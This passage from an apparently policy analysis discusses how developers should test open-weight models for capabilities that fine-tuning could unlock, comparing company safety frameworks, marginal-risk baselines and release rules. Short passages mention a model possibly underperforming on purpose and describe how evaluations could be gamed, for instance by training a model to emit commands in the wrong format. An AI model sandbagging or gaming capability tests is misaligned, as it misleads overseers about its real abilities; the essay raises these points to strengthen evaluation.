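- the share of attempts that ran out of turns or tokens, and the score after raising the limit;
- the share of reinforcement learning groups with both successes and failures, at the start and end of training;
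- whether the score was still rising when training stopped;
- a check that the scoring program accepts correct solutions, and the main problems in a sample of failed attempts that someone read in full;
- the number and type of positive controls, and the result for each one.

Some of these figures can invalidate the main result. If only 2% of groups had mixed results, reinforcement learning barely took place, no matter how much compute was used. If a quarter of attempts hit the turn limit, the evaluators should repeat the test before reporting a failure.

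The conclusion should claim no more than the evidence supports. A developer might write that 5,000 H100-hours of imitation and reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 2% to 6%, that the score had stopped rising, and that the same method brought four of five older models within five points of their best published results. Other researchers could check each part of that statement or try to beat the 6%. They would have much less to check or improve on if the developer wrote only that fine-tuning did not turn the model into an agent.

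## What companies and regulators require, and what developers report

Rules that companies write for themselves, called safety frameworks, largely determine whether anyone seriously tries to fine-tune a model before its release. Anthropic published one of the first in 2023, and more companies followed after the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul. A framework describes the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such frameworks. Some mention fine-tuning or realistic attackers, but the current ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't specify how much computing power or money evaluators should use.

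### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing effort to the kind of access people will have to a model. Evaluators should approximate what the relevant attacker could get out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The framework does not specify how much fine-tuning to do or which skills to target. OpenAI's researchers chose both for gpt-oss by assuming an attacker with a seven-figure budget, but the company is not required to assume the same attacker next time.

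OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, evaluators should either find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound. They could likewise handle a failed attempt at agentic fine-tuning by assuming a score somewhat above the best one they reached.

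OpenAI sets thresholds for three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Agency is not among them, but "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is in a second group that OpenAI is still researching. A fine-tuned model could therefore become a good general agent without crossing any threshold, unless its new skills also raised its results in one of the three categories.

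An earlier version of OpenAI's framework had a broader requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping it. OpenAI still mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights it will release, so the change probably matters most for closed models.

OpenAI's rules may soon change again. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was writing a new version after a model called Astra came close to the highest threshold for cybersecurity. In September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that threshold, but its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework.

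### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy once set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, in its first version from 2023. If that meant training compute, the evaluators of gpt-oss-120b would have had about 21,000 H100-hours under the same rule, or roughly $95,000 at $4.50 an hour. That is more than twice what Together AI used to train DeepSWE, but only a tenth of the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. For one of the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, the share would have been about 156 hours, or $700, which is much less than many attackers could afford.

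In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, evaluators had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse. Training a model to use tools is a basic form of agentic fine-tuning, so this rule came close to requiring the kind of test that a non-agentic model needs.

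Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, does not require fine-tuning or set a standard for elicitation. Anthropic promises more generally to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous.

For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the attacker as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. It does not turn this description of the model's users into a budget for testing. The omission matters less for Anthropic's own models, which are closed, because an attacker would have to steal the weights before fine-tuning them. But the policy also recommends that all developers at this threshold argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with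 stolen or modified weights. A developer releasing an open-weight model could hardly make that argument without having tried to modify the model.

### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to Google DeepMind's models. Evaluators "seek to apply" scaffolding, computing power for running the model, and other augmentations, chosen to fit the threat they are studying. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the passage does not mention it. Google lists agency and tool use among the general abilities a risk assessment must cover.

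Google says evaluations should be conservative because others may work much harder than its own evaluators to bring out a model's abilities, but it does not say how large the safety margin should be. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, where it does not expect any other group to put in much more effort than Google does. That assumption is plausible for a closed model but less so for an open-weight one, because thousands of groups can build on each other's results and could bring out more of the model's abilities even if no single group puts in more effort than Google.

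A model that reaches none of Google's thresholds is acceptable for release, so a test that underestimates the model leads directly to approval. If a model reaches a threshold, Google normally wants to secure the weights against theft, but it can release them anyway if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

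One criterion was whether a company gives reasons to think its elicitation methods match those of the relevant attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that testers should match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but neither gave quantities. Stelling and colleagues do not single out Meta or Amazon on this criterion.

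Companies did worse on a criterion about improvements that people make to a model after training. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft promises to retest its models at least every six months to account for progress in areas including fine-tuning and tools. Retesting works well for a closed model, but a bad result for an open-weight model would come too late to prevent its release.

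Few companies plan to track changes in the outside world, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this measure. Meta scored 25% for noting that lack of money may hinder misuse less over time.

The overall scores are a poor guide to how well a company would handle an open-weight release, because many of the criteria concern closed models. Amazon scored highest for protecting weights from theft (74%), with almost three pages on measures such as encryption, but none of these measures would help once it had published the weights.

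Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written commitments, not what companies do or how well they do it. A company may run better tests than it promises, or break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### What the law adds

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and lists fine-tuning as one technique. It also calls for evaluators to at least match the realistic abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. For an open-weight model, that should mean fine-tuning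 it, since attackers can do the same. The code does not set a fine-tuning budget, so a signatory could choose a small one and argue that it was realistic.

| Document | Fine-tuning | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mentioned for models whose weights OpenAI will release | The attacker in each threat scenario |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Basic fine-tuning required | A realistic attacker |
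| Anthropic, July 2026 | No requirement | A team with millions of dollars, for one threshold only |
| Google, April 2026 | Not named, but may count as an augmentation | Others may try harder than Google |
| Microsoft, as assessed in 2025 | Included in retests every six months | A realistic attacker |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Named as a technique | The realistic abilities of likely misusers |

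California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that never promised to fine-tune its models could hardly be fined for not doing so, which gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company did break such a promise, the maximum fine per violation would be about the price of one test at the low end of OpenAI's assumed budget.

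The UK's AI Security Institute has published non-binding advice on ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, it includes testing models after tampering.

Several of the companies that publish the most capable open-weight models had no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised one in Seoul but not published it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. Many of the published experiments on turning open weights into agents have used Alibaba's Qwen models. Because of these gaps, most of the clauses in the table come from companies whose best models are closed.

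### What developers report

Casper and colleagues checked what developers of open-weight models disclose about safety. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a language model in 2025, and read the technical report for each one's most popular model family. Their review ended in October 2025 and included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano.

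Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after adversarial fine-tuning or other tampering. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, though the discussion for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 was no more than three sentences long. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The researchers also found no tampering tests for the several popular image and video models they checked.

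Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have run tests without publishing them. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the public can check than of how much testing developers do. Some of the ten models were also small, and even a determined attacker might not have been able to make them very dangerous. The survey does not cover newer and stronger models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3.

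Google's case shows that a safety framework may have little effect on an open release. Google already had a framework when it released Gemma 3 in 2025, but its report on the model did not mention tampering tests. One possible reason is that companies write frameworks for their most advanced models. Google's current rules allow a lighter check for models that are not at the frontier, which uses factors such as size and general benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. A model that nobody had trained as an agent could easily look weak in this check and never get the full assessment.

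Developers have little incentive to do more. The tests cost money, can delay a release and may produce embarrassing results, while a rival that skips them can release sooner. Developers also have no standard procedure to follow. Casper and colleagues describe two recent toolkits for tampering tests, but neither covers all the ways of modifying a model, and small choices such as the learning rate can change the results a great deal.

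Casper and colleagues also worry that developers could game evaluations with superficial safeguards if nobody tests for tampering. A developer could easily do this in an agency evaluation by training the model to write its commands in the wrong format. The model would then fail almost every agent task until someone spent a few dollars correcting the format.

### Outside tests after release

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, even if the developer does not. University groups and start-ups have produced much of the evidence on how far fine-tuning can turn open-weight models into agents, usually because they wanted better agents. They did not need the developer's permission to train the models or publish the results.

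Researchers who test open-weight models may still face legal risks. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who test a model in good faith. Some use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage such tests. A developer would give up very little by offering a safe harbour, since people who won't respect its terms already have the weights.

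Tests run after a model's release can show companies and governments what attacks to prepare for and inform the decision whether to publish the next model, though they come too late to affect the decision on the model tested. If outsiders turned the last three models in a family into good agents for less than $10,000 each, the developer would need a strong reason to expect a different result from the fourth.

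### Outside tests before release

Outside evaluators need the developer's help to influence the release itself. One option is to work inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was starting such an arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will work in a secure environment on site, evaluating its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Their work is not aimed at open-weight releases, but the arrangement would suit a fine-tuning test because the unreleased weights and the more dangerous fine-tuned version could both stay on site.

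Anthropic relies more on outside review of its own reports. It requires a full review if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers see an almost complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence and reasoning. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review of any report, public or private. Anthropic describes its use of outside reviewers as an experiment. A good reviewer could notice that a fine-tuning test had used too little data or stopped too early, but would need access to the model to find out whether a better attempt would have worked.

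Third, the developer could offer fine-tuning as an online service for a few months before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss this as one way of releasing a model in stages. Customers would upload training data and use the resulting model, while the developer kept the weights and watched what happened. The developer would want to restrict the data as little as possible, so that it could see realistic misuse. This would be a cheap way to test a supposedly non-agentic model, because many customers would try to make agents out of it for ordinary business reasons. The main weakness is that most such services allow only some kinds of training. When METR studied GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface, it could use only supervised fine-tuning.

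Whichever arrangement a developer chooses, outsiders need to be able to report unfavorable results. In the SaferAI assessment, all twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and none scored above 25% on letting outsiders help design or check the tests. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was typical in needing OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI's new assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay is a serious problem if the developer releases the weights in the meantime. A developer could avoid this by agreeing not to release the model until the evaluators have published at least their main scores.

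### What outside evaluators would need

Evaluators would need permission to change the weights and access to a nearly final version of the model. They should also get the base model, because post-training may have made agency harder to bring out. If they want to forecast when an ability will appear, they should get copies saved during pre-training as well. The developer should tell them whether the training data included records of agents at work, because a low score is much stronger evidence of limited agency if the model has already been trained on such records.

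They would also need enough time. Training DeepSWE took six days on 64 chips, so a team with the same hardware and two weeks could complete two such runs but would have no time left to try the method on models known to have the ability.

Spending $1 million on each of the ten model families in Casper and colleagues' survey would buy about 2.2 million H100-hours in total, slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. A government institute or a fund paid for by several developers might be able to afford that, but a university could not. It would be cheaper to give every model a short run and spend more only on those that improve quickly, although this would sometimes miss a model that improves late. Some selection is unavoidable because Hugging Face hosts far more models than anyone could test. Casper and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows which attacks are worth running and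 which are redundant.

The practice environments would be easier to share than the computing power. If one organisation maintained a large collection of automatically scored agent tasks, evaluators could use it for every release and compare the results across developers. Evaluators would have to keep the final test tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them.

The collection should also cover other ways of modifying a model. Most research on tampering has looked at fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list several alternatives, including merging, which combines the weights of different models. If someone has already trained an agent from the same base model, an attacker might be able to merge it with the new release at almost no cost. Evaluators could check this in an afternoon, before spending anything on training.

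## Absolute risk and risk relative to models already available

If fine-tuning brings a model to 55% on a set of agent tasks and the best open-weight model already available reaches 20%, that could be a strong reason not to release the new model. If another open-weight model already reaches 60%, the release would add little risk. OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines have all used such comparisons to help justify publishing a model's weights.

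### Marginal risk and absolute limits

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if anyone can find the same information online.

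They recommend assessing it in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Comparing benchmark scores helps mainly with the fourth step.

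The NTIA, a US government agency, used a stricter definition in a 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies and less powerful AI, and the risk from weights already released. The last condition matters most to a developer with a new open-weight model.

Let O(B) be the highest reachable capability, on budget B, of any open-weight model already available. A developer can then apply two different tests to a new model M:

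- a marginal test, R(M, B) − O(B) ≤ m, where m is the largest increase the developer will accept;
- an absolute test, R(M, B) ≤ L, where L is a fixed limit.

Suppose the allowed margin m is 5 points and the absolute limit L is 50%. A model that reaches 55% when the best existing one reaches 52% passes the marginal test but fails the absolute one. A model that reaches 40% when the best existing one reaches 20% fails the marginal test but passes the absolute one. The best existing score, O(B), rises whenever anyone publishes a better model, while L stays the same until someone decides to change it.

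Neither source recommends relying on marginal risk alone. The NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is too incomplete to use for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

Findings about marginal risk can also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance between the two would not change dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost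 of roughly $1,000 per release. Another model with the same abilities could carry out the same attacks but would now add almost no marginal risk.

### The release of Inkling

Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists agents and coding assistants among the intended uses, so Inkling doesn't count as a non-agentic model. But Thinking Machines explained its decision to release the weights in more detail than most companies do, and it relied mainly on marginal risk.

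Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* mainly examines whether publishing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company first ran its own tests, which covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings, and responses to harmful requests, both in conversation and when the model acted as an agent with tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

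Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. According to Thinking Machines, they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where they compared safeguards, they did not find that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker.

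Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and cybersecurity tests, where they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it describes no further training in biology or security, and it describes none in agent skills. It did evaluate Inkling's agentic capability in its loss-of-control tests and found it materially below that of leading public models.

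The missing agent training probably matters little for Inkling, which was already a capable agent at release. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released the month before, scored higher than Inkling on all six agent benchmarks for which the model card lists both models. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified (80.0% for GLM-5.2, 77.6% for Inkling) and large on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks (82.7% for GLM-5.2, 63.8% for Inkling).

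The same study would be much less informative about a model released as a non-agent. With its refusals removed, the model might still fail nearly every task, and it would then look far less dangerous than existing open models even if an attacker could fine-tune it into a capable agent.

Thinking Machines did not publish its scores on the weapons and hacking tests or how much fine-tuning it did. The programmer Simon Willison noted, in *Inkling* (2026), that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs. Readers can check the comparison of agent skills, but have to rely on the company's claims about weapons and hacking.

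The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It also wrote that it is "important but not sufficient" to show that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities, so it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, customisability or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

A new model can make capabilities more accessible without raising the best available score. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, released on July 30, outscored the larger Inkling on nine of ten agent benchmarks. Its compressed version runs on two H200 chips, while Inkling's needs eight, so an attacker could get similar results for much less money. The change in accessibility was small, however, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size, scored within four points of Inkling-Small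 on all four coding benchmarks.

### Choosing a fair baseline

Measuring marginal risk properly requires fine-tuning the rival models as well as the new one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune the rivals or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst the rivals could do. The comparison therefore overstates how much risk gpt-oss added.

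Suppose a new model scores 40% after fine-tuning, while the best model already available scores 30% as released and would score 38% after the same fine-tuning. The increase appears to be 10 points if only the new model is fine-tuned, but it is 2 points when both are.

OpenAI made two further comparisons that reduce this problem. It tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It also compared the original gpt-oss, without browsing, with the unmodified rivals. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored about as high as gpt-oss or higher. But gpt-oss did significantly better than every rival at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with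 o3, so they did not measure what it added beyond existing open models.

Fine-tuning only the new model before comparing it with models already available is a mistake, but it errs on the side of caution. If the fine-tuned model barely beats the unmodified ones, it would probably not beat them by more if they had the same training. However, the unequal comparison might lead a developer to withhold a model that adds almost no risk.

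The opposite mistake is more dangerous, and it is easy to make with a non-agentic model. Suppose a new model completes 2% of agent tasks as shipped, while the best open-weight agent completes 50%. The new model looks harmless by comparison, but if fine-tuning would bring it to 65% and the existing agent to 55%, releasing it raises the best score available to attackers by 10 points.

Treating every model alike doesn't solve this if none of them is fine-tuned. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, with three open-weight rivals. Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to explore such tests in future. On the 40 security challenges in Cybench, with ten attempts at each, the results were close:

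| Model | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% |
| Code World Model | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.5% |

None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that its model posed no additional risk of this kind and released the weights. The test results are reasonable evidence about the risk from people who use the models as they are, but weaker evidence about the risk from people who fine-tune them or download a version someone else has fine-tuned, because models with similar scores can respond very differently to training.

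Refusals can distort the baseline too. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a challenge without trying to solve it, which may have contributed to its score of zero on the hardest challenges. If an existing model doesn't attempt tasks it could solve, the new model appears to add more risk than it does. Evaluators should remove refusals from every model they compare.

Small differences are also hard to measure. If two models each attempt 500 tasks once and both succeed about half the time, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about six percentage points, assuming their results are independent. That is too imprecise to enforce a five-point limit. Using more tasks reduces the margin, and running both models on the same tasks usually does too.

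Fine-tuning three rivals on a $1 million budget each would add $3 million to the cost of a test. It would be cheaper to use versions that other people have already fine-tuned. The scores of these versions give a lower bound on O(B), as long as their training cost no more than the assumed budget. Any error would then overstate the new model's marginal risk, which is safer than understating it.

### How small increases add up

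Even a fair marginal test can allow a large increase in danger over several releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight models could gradually reach high or critical levels of risk without a clear jump in risk at any single release.

Suppose the best open-weight model can reach 30% on a set of dangerous agent tasks, and every developer refuses to release a model that would raise the best score by more than five points. Developers then release ten models, each scoring three points higher than the last.

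| Release | Best score before | New model's score | Increase from this release | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 33% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2nd | 33% | 36% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 7th | 48% | 51% | 3 points | 21 points |
| 10th | 57% | 60% | 3 points | 30 points |

All ten models pass the test, but together they double the score available to attackers. This could happen even if ten different companies each released one model and followed their own rules honestly. An absolute limit of 50% would have stopped the seventh release.

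Developers could avoid this by always comparing new models with the best open model that was available on a fixed date. With the same five-point allowance, they would have to stop at the second release. If they allowed a total increase of 20 points instead, the rule would be the same as an absolute limit of 50%.

Real increases can be much larger than three points. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and the newer Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The best open result thus rose from 34% of the steps to 53%, although the later steps are harder. The British and American agencies that ran the test judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once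 someone had directed it and given it initial access.

CAISI had judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, so it was the natural baseline for Inkling. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service one day after Inkling and planned to publish its weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If Moonshot kept to that plan, the baseline had risen by the time Inkling-Small came out three days after that date. Any company that publishes a more dangerous model makes the marginal test easier for every other developer to pass, so the least cautious company can end up setting the standard for the rest.

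### When withholding a model achieves little

Supporters of marginal tests can reply that an absolute limit does little good once other models have exceeded it. If an equally dangerous model is already public, attackers will use that one. A developer that withholds its model then makes people almost no safer and gives up the benefits of openness, such as letting hospitals run a model without sending patients' data to another company.

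The reply that an equally capable model is already available is convincing if that model's weights are public, it can reach the same level on the same budget, and it is no harder to run or modify. The reply is much weaker if the only equal models are closed. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards can fail. But the developers of closed models can at least monitor users and block some of them, and publishing an equally capable open model removes those controls.

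In that case, withholding the model keeps its abilities out of uncontrolled use until another open-weight model catches up. Estimates of the lag between open and closed models suggest how long that might take. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general capability from January to May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The lag varies considerably with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a longer lag on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because developers can train for public ones.

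| Source | What it measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

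Open models seem to be further behind on tasks that require sustained agency. In AISI's tests of narrow security skills, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or agency. If agency was the problem, agentic fine-tuning might close part of the gap. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

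If these estimates hold, withholding a model that matches the best closed ones would delay similar open weights by roughly four to seven months. AISI sees that time as a chance for defenders to use closed models to find and fix weaknesses. The delay would be shorter for a model only slightly ahead of the best open one, and close to zero for a model that is no better.

A developer should be careful about counting rival models that don't exist yet. If a company publishes a model today because someone else will probably publish an equal one in four months, attackers get that capability four months earlier. Other developers can also learn from the released model or train on its outputs, so their next models may arrive sooner. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large advances in cybersecurity that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview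 and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The developer of a non-agentic model has to place the fine-tuned version, not the shipped one, on this timeline. Suppose the shipped model can barely use a command line, but after fine-tuning it matches the best closed agents of a month ago. With a lag of four to seven months, its weights would give attackers an agent three to six months ahead of anything else they could download.

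## Rules for deciding on release

Suppose a developer has built a non-agentic model and has decided not to publish anything that could become an agent scoring 50% or more on a set of dangerous tasks. The model scores 8% as built. Evaluators fine-tune it on a modest budget and reach 27%. They forecast from their training curves that an attacker with the full assumed budget would reach between 39% and 60%.

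The developer could apply any of four rules:

| Rule | Release the model if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped score | the shipped model scores below 50% | Release (8%) |
| Fine-tuned score | the best version the evaluators built scores below 50% | Release (27%) |
| Forecast | the upper end of the forecast, plus a safety margin, is below 50% | Do not release (60% before any margin) |
| Expected value | the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm | Depends on the assumed probabilities and values |

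### Relying on a measured score

The shipped-score rule is cheap to apply and outsiders can easily check the result, but it compares the wrong model with the threshold. One possible fix is to lower the threshold for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of shipped capability than a closed one.

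It is hard to decide how much lower the threshold should be. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score in SWE-agent by 38 points. If the developer subtracted 38 points from its threshold, the new limit would be 12%, and the invented model would still pass with 8%, even though an attacker might raise its score by as much as 52 points. A deduction large enough to cover that increase would block every model that scored above zero, including those that fine-tuning barely improves.

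Tse and colleagues also say that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned-score rule partly follows this advice. But the 27% is only a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve, because the evaluators reached it on their own budget. The rule is reasonably safe if the evaluators spent as much as the attacker could and used methods at least as good, which they did not do in this example.

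The rule also rewards poor fine-tuning, because a developer that fine-tunes its model badly gets a lower score and permission to publish. An example protocol for testing autonomy, from METR (2024), explains how easy it would be to get a low score deliberately. Most models are badly prepared for long tasks by default, so a developer could just make little effort to train its model to succeed, without seeing the test questions or training the model to fail.

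### Forecasts and safety margins

Let U(B) be the upper end of the forecast for an attacker with budget B, m the safety margin, and L the limit. Under the forecast rule, the developer releases the model only if

U(B) + m < L.

METR outlines a similar procedure. Evaluators test the model, adjust its score for improvements that might come later, and compare the result with a threshold. When the decision is whether to publish weights, the adjustment should account for the fine-tuning that other people might do.

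This rule gives developers a better incentive, because a short, careless experiment should produce a wide forecast with a high upper end. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a reason to test more thoroughly. The developer could also cheat by claiming more certainty than it has, but outsiders can detect this over time by comparing its forecasts with later results. If its 90% ranges contain the eventual result only 60% of the time, they are too narrow.

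A forecast also needs a stated level of confidence. Suppose 39% to 60% is a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true figure is higher than 60%. A developer that used the middle of the range, 49.5%, would release the model because that is below its 50% limit. But if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that the true figure is at least 50% is about 47%.

METR recommends testing until the 95% confidence interval is entirely below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it. More test runs reduce random error, but random error is a small part of the uncertainty here. With 500 tasks, the measured 27% has a margin of error of about four points either way, while the forecast range is 21 points wide. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about what further training would do, so the evaluators would learn more from a longer training run than from more tests of the current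 version.

The safety margin covers improvements that the forecast leaves out, such as better training methods and scaffolds. Later work on Qwen3-32B scored 17 points higher than DeepSWE. With a margin of that size, a model would pass only if the upper end of its forecast was below 33%. This is demanding, but a smaller margin would not have covered the later gains on Qwen3-32B. If the forecast already allows for later methods, the developer should reduce the margin to avoid counting them twice.

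OpenAI says it uses safety margins too. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 account of how the company meets new AI laws, says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. For the invented model, this practice would lead to the same decision as the forecast rule.

### Weighing harm against benefit

The forecast rule leaves out the model's benefits to people. It leads to the same decision for a model that would help cure a common disease and for a slightly better chatbot if their forecasts are the same. The expected-value rule includes the benefits, but it needs several numbers that nobody can measure well.

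Let p be the chance that an attacker could turn the model into an agent above the limit. Let a be the chance of a serious attack if so, b the chance if not, and D the damage. Then

expected harm = D × [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

These probabilities should cover only attacks that would not have happened without the release. For the invented model, p is 47%. Suppose b is 0.2% and the release would bring $300 million in benefits.

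| Chance of an attack if the agent is above the limit | Damage | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 billion | $209 million | Release |
| 5% | $20 billion | $491 million | Do not release |
| 2% | $200 billion | $2.1 billion | Do not release |

If the damage is $20 billion, the decision changes when a is about 3%. Existing evidence can't reliably distinguish a 2% chance of such an attack from a 5% chance, so two honest teams could easily reach opposite decisions.

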